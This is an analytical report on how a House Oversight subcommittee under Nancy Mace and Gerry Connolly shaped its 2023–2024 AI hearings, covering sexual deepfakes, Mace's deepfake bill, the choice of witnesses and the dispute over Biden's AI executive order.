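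John Shehan of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children said that his organization received more than 36 million reports of suspected child exploitation in 2023, of which 4,700, or about one in 7,700, involved generative AI. It had received no such reports before that year, and the true number of cases was probably higher. Shehan said that most AI companies were making little effort to find and report child sexual abuse material, and more than 70 percent of the AI-related reports came from platforms other than AI companies.

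At the November hearing, Mace and Connolly were both hopeful about technical remedies. Mace pointed to voluntary standards for recording a file's provenance, meaning its origin and any changes made to it. Mounir Ibrahim of Truepic, which sells this technology, explained that when a phone takes a photo, it can attach the time, date and location and protect that record cryptographically. Connolly favored watermarks on AI-generated media and more federal funding for detection research.

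But detection was not working well. David Doermann, a computer scientist who used to run research programs at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, put its accuracy at perhaps 85 percent. He added that even 99.9 percent would not be enough for the largest platforms. At that rate, a detector would wrongly flag about 1,000 of every million genuine videos.

Sam Gregory, who leads the human rights group WITNESS, pointed out that provenance and detection help people tell real images from fake ones, but that a sexual deepfake can humiliate its victim even when everyone knows it is fake. So those remedies, which Mace and Connolly had emphasized, could help with false news from Ukraine but would do much less for the girls in New Jersey. Gregory and Overton both told Mace that Congress should legislate.

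Connolly agreed but thought such a law would be hard to write. He imagined a satirist using AI to portray a politician as the emperor with no clothes, and asked Overton where satire ended and pornography began. He noted that public officials have to tolerate more than private citizens do under *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the Supreme Court's 1964 libel decision. He thought the New Jersey girls were a much simpler case because they were private individuals and "pure victims."

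### Mace's deepfake bill

Mace introduced her answer on March 6, 2024. A 2022 federal law already let people sue anyone who shared real intimate images of them without consent, but in November she had pointed out that it did not clearly cover deepfakes. Her bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Protect Victims of Digital Exploitation and Manipulation Act of 2024* (2024), would have created a federal crime with a penalty of up to five years in prison, a fine or both. To convict someone, prosecutors would have had to prove that:

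- the person made or distributed a "digital forgery," or caused someone else to, knowingly or recklessly;
- the forgery showed an identifiable individual's intimate body parts or sexual activity, and would look authentic to a reasonable person; and
- that individual had not consented.

The bill exempted good-faith uses such as crime reporting, legal proceedings and medical treatment. It also protected online services from liability for what their users posted, unless they knowingly or recklessly distributed a forgery themselves.

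The bill partly settles Connolly's question about the naked emperor. A cartoon would be legal because nobody would mistake it for a photograph. A realistic nude image of the same politician would probably be a crime, since the bill has no exception for satire and requires consent "whether or not the individual is a public figure." A realistic fake with a prominent label is harder to classify because the label might stop a reasonable person from thinking it authentic. The image might then fall outside the bill even though, as Gregory had said, it could still do harm.

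Mace presented the bill on March 21 as an example of closing a loophole. She said it would ensure that people who distribute nonconsensual pornography could not escape prosecution just because they had altered it with AI. Many state laws did have this gap because they covered only real images. But nine days earlier, Mace had complained that at the federal level, victims of real images could sue but often had no criminal law to rely on. Her bill did not cover unaltered images, so on its own it would have treated some fakes more harshly than real images.

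The bill may also have been broader than she suggested. It covered people who made a forgery as well as those who shared it, and anyone who recklessly "causes" one to be made. A prosecutor might have tried to use that wording against the developer of an app that removes the clothes from people in photos.

At the March 12 hearing, the witnesses disagreed about how much new law was needed. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a technology trade group, said that AI was already "heavily regulated" because laws against fraud and harassment applied to it, but he wanted Congress to fill specific gaps. For example, he said that the law on child sexual abuse material required a real photograph. He overstated this gap, because the federal definition already included images altered to show an identifiable child in sexual conduct. Ari Waldman, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, replied that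 enforcing current laws was not enough. Victims can rarely get an image off the internet once it has spread, so he thought the law had to deter people from making it.

Mace told Szabo that she wanted to find the gaps, but she agreed with Waldman that civil damages were not enough. Connolly asked both men to send him lists of gaps that Congress could fill. He had already cosponsored a bill by Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, that would let prosecutors charge people who share sexual deepfakes and let victims sue them. Mace was a sponsor of a bill by Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to give victims stronger rights to sue, according to LegiScan's *US HB7569* (2024).

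Mace and Connolly both supported these bills but differed on AI regulation. For Mace, deepfakes showed that Congress could deal with a specific harm and otherwise leave AI to existing law. Connolly cited the abuse images in AI training data as a warning against leaving the technology unregulated. Mace's bill would not have solved that problem, because it would have punished people for making or sharing forgeries without requiring developers to check their training data. Shehan had suggested that developers not train models on public image collections that often contain abuse material, and that Congress consider making AI platforms liable for helping to create more of it. Neither Mace nor Connolly took up those suggestions at the hearing.

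Mace's bill went to the House Judiciary Committee on the day she introduced it and got no further, according to Congress Docket's *Protect Victims of Digital Exploitation and Manipulation Act of 2024* (2024). Congress later passed a different bill, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025. The act made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or AI-generated, and required online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. In July 2025, Mace introduced a bill with tougher penalties for people who share such images or threaten to, according to the Office of Rep. Nancy Mace's *Rep. Nancy Mace Files Bill To Crack Down On Revenge Porn* (2025).

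## How their views shaped the hearings and the choice of witnesses

Mace's views most clearly shaped the two hearings of March 2024, one on a harm she was trying to outlaw and the other on an order she considered partly illegal. The earlier hearings are harder to trace to either member's views on regulation. Connolly helped plan the agenda at the start but could not set it, and from November 2023 the Democrats usually had one witness on each panel.

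### How a hearing comes together

Once the chair has a subject and an approved date, committee staff usually find the witnesses, and each receives a formal letter explaining the hearing's purpose. Toregas (2024), whom the Democrats invited to the January 2024 workforce hearing, began by referring to the purpose given in his letter. The Democrats, who were in the minority, could choose their own witness, but that witness still had to address the subject the Republicans had chosen.

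House Rule XI lets minority-party members call their own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing if most of them ask before the hearing ends. It doesn't guarantee them as many witnesses as the majority. Chairs usually avoid a second day by letting the minority choose a witness for the main panel.

At the first hearing, in March 2023, Connolly thanked Mace for consulting him about the agenda, which is the best direct evidence of his influence. Kweisi Mfume, a Maryland Democrat, also thanked them for "having discussions that led us to this point," according to the House Oversight Committee transcript. Neither Connolly nor Mfume said who had first suggested AI as a topic.

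That cooperation had reached its limits by November 2023, when Connolly opened the first deepfake hearing by complaining that the subcommittee had "yet again" not scheduled a hearing on the scorecard that grades agencies under his 2014 technology law. According to the House Oversight Committee transcript, he said that there had been 15 such hearings and that the effort had saved more than $25 billion. The scorecard was probably the subject he cared about most, but he could only request a hearing on it.

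### Who testified

| Hearing | Witnesses not labeled as minority | Minority witness |
|---|---|---|
| March 8, 2023 | Eric Schmidt, Special Competitive Studies Project; Aleksander Mądry, MIT; Scott Crowder, IBM; Merve Hickok, Center for AI and Digital Policy | No label |
| September 14, 2023 | Arati Prabhakar, White House science office; Craig Martell, Defense Department; Eric Hysen, Department of Homeland Security | No label |
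| November 8, 2023 | Mounir Ibrahim, Truepic; David Doermann, University at Buffalo; Sam Gregory, WITNESS | Spencer Overton, George Washington University |
| December 6, 2023 | Samuel Hammond, Foundation for American Innovation; Daniel Ho, Stanford; Kate Goodloe, BSA; Ross Nodurft, Alliance for Digital Innovation | Rumman Chowdhury, Harvard |
| January 17, 2024 | William Scherlis, Carnegie Mellon; Timi Hadra, IBM | Costis Toregas, George Washington University |
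| March 12, 2024 | Dorota Mani, parent; John Shehan, National Center for Missing and Exploited Children; Carl Szabo, NetChoice | Probably Ari Waldman, University of California, Irvine |
| March 21, 2024 | Adam Thierer, R Street Institute; Jennifer Huddleston, Cato Institute; Neil Chilson, Abundance Institute | Nicol Turner Lee, Brookings Institution |

Waldman's place in the table is inferred from the other late panels, which each had one minority witness, and from his argument that existing law was not enough.

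The first panel was the most mixed. Hickok said the country was not ready for a technological revolution and urged Congress to legislate. Mądry called regulation "a very important tool" but warned against rushing it. Schmidt mostly wanted to beat China, but he also said online platforms should have to publish how their algorithms work and be held to what they publish. Crowder asked for more federal spending on quantum computing, which Mace and Connolly had already legislated on together.

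Hickok may have been the Democrats' choice. She spoke last, as witnesses labeled as the minority's did at later hearings, and Mace introduced her in one sentence after giving the other three witnesses full biographies. In January 2024, Connolly also entered a statement from Hickok's organization into the record. None of this proves she was the Democrats' choice, and the panel doesn't divide neatly by party.

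The subject of the September 2023 hearing largely determined the witnesses, because only officials could answer for how agencies were using AI. Mace thanked Prabhakar for coming in person when other agencies sent "the assistant to the assistant to the assistant." She then asked how often Prabhakar had briefed Biden on AI and how well he understood it. "I think it is excellent," Prabhakar replied, according to the House Oversight Committee transcript. As a Republican chair, Mace might have asked a Democratic president's adviser those questions regardless of her own views on AI.

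The House Oversight Committee first scheduled the November deepfake hearing for October 24, with Dana Rao of Adobe as a witness alongside Doermann and Gregory. By the time the committee published *Mace Announces Hearing on Deepfakes* (2023), Ibrahim of Truepic had replaced Rao. Adobe and Truepic both belong to the coalition behind an open provenance standard, so the Republicans still had a witness from a company that backed the kind of voluntary remedy Mace favored. Nick Langworthy, a New York Republican, may also have influenced the list, since he introduced Doermann as a witness from his part of the state.

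The January 2024 panel also matched Mace's interests fairly closely. She said that short courses and non-degree certificates could help fill technology jobs, according to the hearing transcript in the House Oversight Committee's *Toward an AI-Ready Workforce* (2024). One of her planned witnesses was Richard Levin, a former president of Yale who advised the online course company Coursera. He fell ill, so she entered his testimony into the record. Connolly talked more about paid internships in government. But the two agreed on this subject, and Scherlis praised the AI training bill they had introduced together.

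Mace's announcements of the November and January hearings left out the minority witnesses. The House Oversight Committee's *Mace Announces Hearing on Moving Toward an AI Ready Workforce* lists Scherlis, Hadra and Levin but not Toregas, and the deepfake announcement omits Overton. The two parties seem to have chosen their witnesses separately, so the announced names are probably a reasonable guide to the Republicans' choices.

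The March 12, 2024, hearing was the most closely connected to Mace's own work. She called it to examine how intimate deepfakes harm women and children, MeriTalk reported, and she used it to promote the bill she had introduced six days earlier. Mani and Shehan could both speak about the harm the bill addressed. Connolly also had a reason to want the hearing, because he already supported a similar bill.

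### The same order under two titles

The December 2023 and March 2024 hearings are the best to compare because both were about Biden's executive order. At the December hearing, titled "White House Policy on AI," Mace said "no one can yet judge the impact" of the order or of OMB's draft guidance. She wanted to know how the guidance would affect agencies and the businesses that supply them. The public comment period had closed the day before, which she called "perfect timing."

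Her witnesses suited those questions. Goodloe and Nodurft represented companies that sell technology to the government. Ho had studied how agencies carried out two earlier orders on AI, and Mace cited his work on the administration's missed deadlines when she questioned him. Republicans probably invited Ho, a Stanford professor who largely supported Biden's order, partly because of that research.

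The main disagreement in December was over how quickly and how carefully the government should adopt AI:

- Hammond feared that the order's "excess focus on hypothetical harms" could slow agencies down. He wanted Congress to find out which federal jobs AI could automate or assist.
- Ho thought some of OMB's safeguards made no sense for routine uses. The draft would have let people opt out of AI and have a human review their case instead, but the Postal Service had used machines to read handwritten zip codes since 1965. Letting people opt out of that would mean hiring thousands of employees to read digits. He also opposed licensing the developers of large models, because it would concentrate power in a few companies.
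- Goodloe praised the order's use of NIST's risk framework but said that the effects of its new reporting duties would depend on how the administration carried them out.
- Nodurft was the most critical. He said OMB had left industry too little time to comment, and that vague terms such as "meaningful impact" would lead agencies to apply the rules differently. Smaller companies might then stop selling to the government.
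- Chowdhury, the minority witness, wanted agencies to check whether an AI system would do better than spending the same money on improving the current one.

None of the five questioned Biden's authority to issue the order.

The March 21 hearing was titled "White House Overreach on AI," which presumed that Biden's executive order went too far. Mace asked the witnesses to explain where the order "exceeds the President's legitimate authority" and where it could hold back innovation. The three majority witnesses came from think tanks that favor light regulation, and all objected to Biden's use of the Defense Production Act. Chilson also argued that the order defined AI so broadly that it could cover insurance models and ordinary business software. When Turner Lee began to disagree, Mace told her, "You are going to be the one dissenter this morning."

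The Democrats had one witness at each hearing, so the change in balance came from the Republicans' choices. The March witnesses are very unlikely to have changed Mace's mind, because she called the rule illegal in her opening statement, before any of them spoke. She had read their written testimony by then, but the subcommittee had presumably chosen its subject before requesting any. So her view, or one she shared with Comer and the staff, probably came before the choice of witnesses and helped shape it.

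The contrast between the two panels was only partial, though. Thierer told the March hearing that some of the order's other provisions were "more reasonable," and Chilson expected some of the work on the government's own AI to be productive, according to the House Oversight Committee transcript. Much of the contrast came from Mace's questions, and the December witnesses might have raised legal doubts if she had asked.

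In December, Hammond had defended the reporting rule that Mace attacked in March. His absence from the second panel is only weak evidence that witnesses were selected for their views, because nobody testified at more than one of the seven hearings. Mace did have him back in September 2025.

### Did the earlier witnesses all back the order?

Connolly said in March that the December witnesses had testified "unanimously," and he read out three passages to show that Republican witnesses supported the order. The first two came from Ho and the third from Goodloe, though Connolly attributed them to "one Republican witness," "another Republican Majority witness" and "another." He quoted neither Hammond nor Nodurft, who had expressed more reservations.

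His claim probably went back to a question he had asked in December, when he suggested to the panel that the order was "a good start" despite worries about unintended consequences. Hammond, Ho and Chowdhury said yes, according to the House Oversight Committee transcript, and Connolly then asked for the record to show that everyone had agreed. Goodloe and Nodurft did not object and may have nodded, but the transcript contains no answer from either.

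"Unanimously" was a modest exaggeration. Nodurft's complaints were mainly about OMB's draft, and Hammond mostly wanted the government to adopt AI faster. No December witness asked Biden to withdraw the order.

The quotations were less useful against the argument Connolly faced in March. Ho had praised the order's attention to safety, investment, talent and leadership, and Goodloe had welcomed its recognition of the NIST framework, but neither passage was about the Defense Production Act. Chilson could just as easily have quoted Ho's statement that the executive branch could not fully succeed without Congress. Connolly didn't use Hammond's defense of the reporting rule, which would have served him better.

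Connolly also used Chowdhury's line that "brakes help you drive faster" to answer people who say that regulation stifles growth. The line came from a narrower discussion, in which Summer Lee, a Pennsylvania Democrat, asked Chowdhury what stopped companies from putting ethical principles into practice. Chowdhury answered that companies hesitate to adopt unreliable AI because a system that invents facts or discriminates is bad for customers. She said they were looking for "sensible boundaries and not barriers" and needed tools that fit into the way they build products. Connolly's extension of her point was fair, since Chowdhury went on to mention common rules and standards, but she had not offered evidence that legal requirements speed up innovation.

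### Other explanations for the agenda

The timing of Biden's order partly explains the hearing schedule. The subcommittee had a reason to meet in December, while OMB was still revising its guidance, and in March, when the disputed reporting rule was new. But the order cannot explain why the subcommittee took up deepfakes, because the November hearing was originally scheduled for six days before Biden signed it.

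The subcommittee's jurisdiction explains the hearings on agencies and the federal workforce. Those subjects would have been natural choices for almost any chair, and Connolly pointed out in September 2023 that Will Hurd, a Republican who had led an earlier version of the subcommittee, had held three hearings on AI. Jurisdiction also partly explains the March 21 hearing, since the Oversight Committee examines what presidents do. It explains the deepfake hearings least well, because pornography made by private individuals has little to do with federal computers or contracts. Those hearings are therefore better evidence of what Mace, and to a lesser degree Connolly, cared about.

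Party politics alone could explain the word "overreach," regardless of Mace's views on AI. Comer's Republican committee was investigating a Democratic administration in an election year. The transcripts from March 2023 to March 2024 list the same six senior majority staff members, so turnover at that level doesn't explain the new tone. Staff members could still have suggested the title or the think tanks, perhaps after reading the state attorneys general's letter in February.

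The published record does not show who proposed each witness, who declined, or who wrote the titles, though emails and staff memos might. The label "minority witness" identifies a party, not a person. Overton, Chowdhury and Turner Lee all warned about discrimination, as Connolly had, but Lee and Ayanna Pressley had also raised it, and Democratic staff may have chosen the witnesses.
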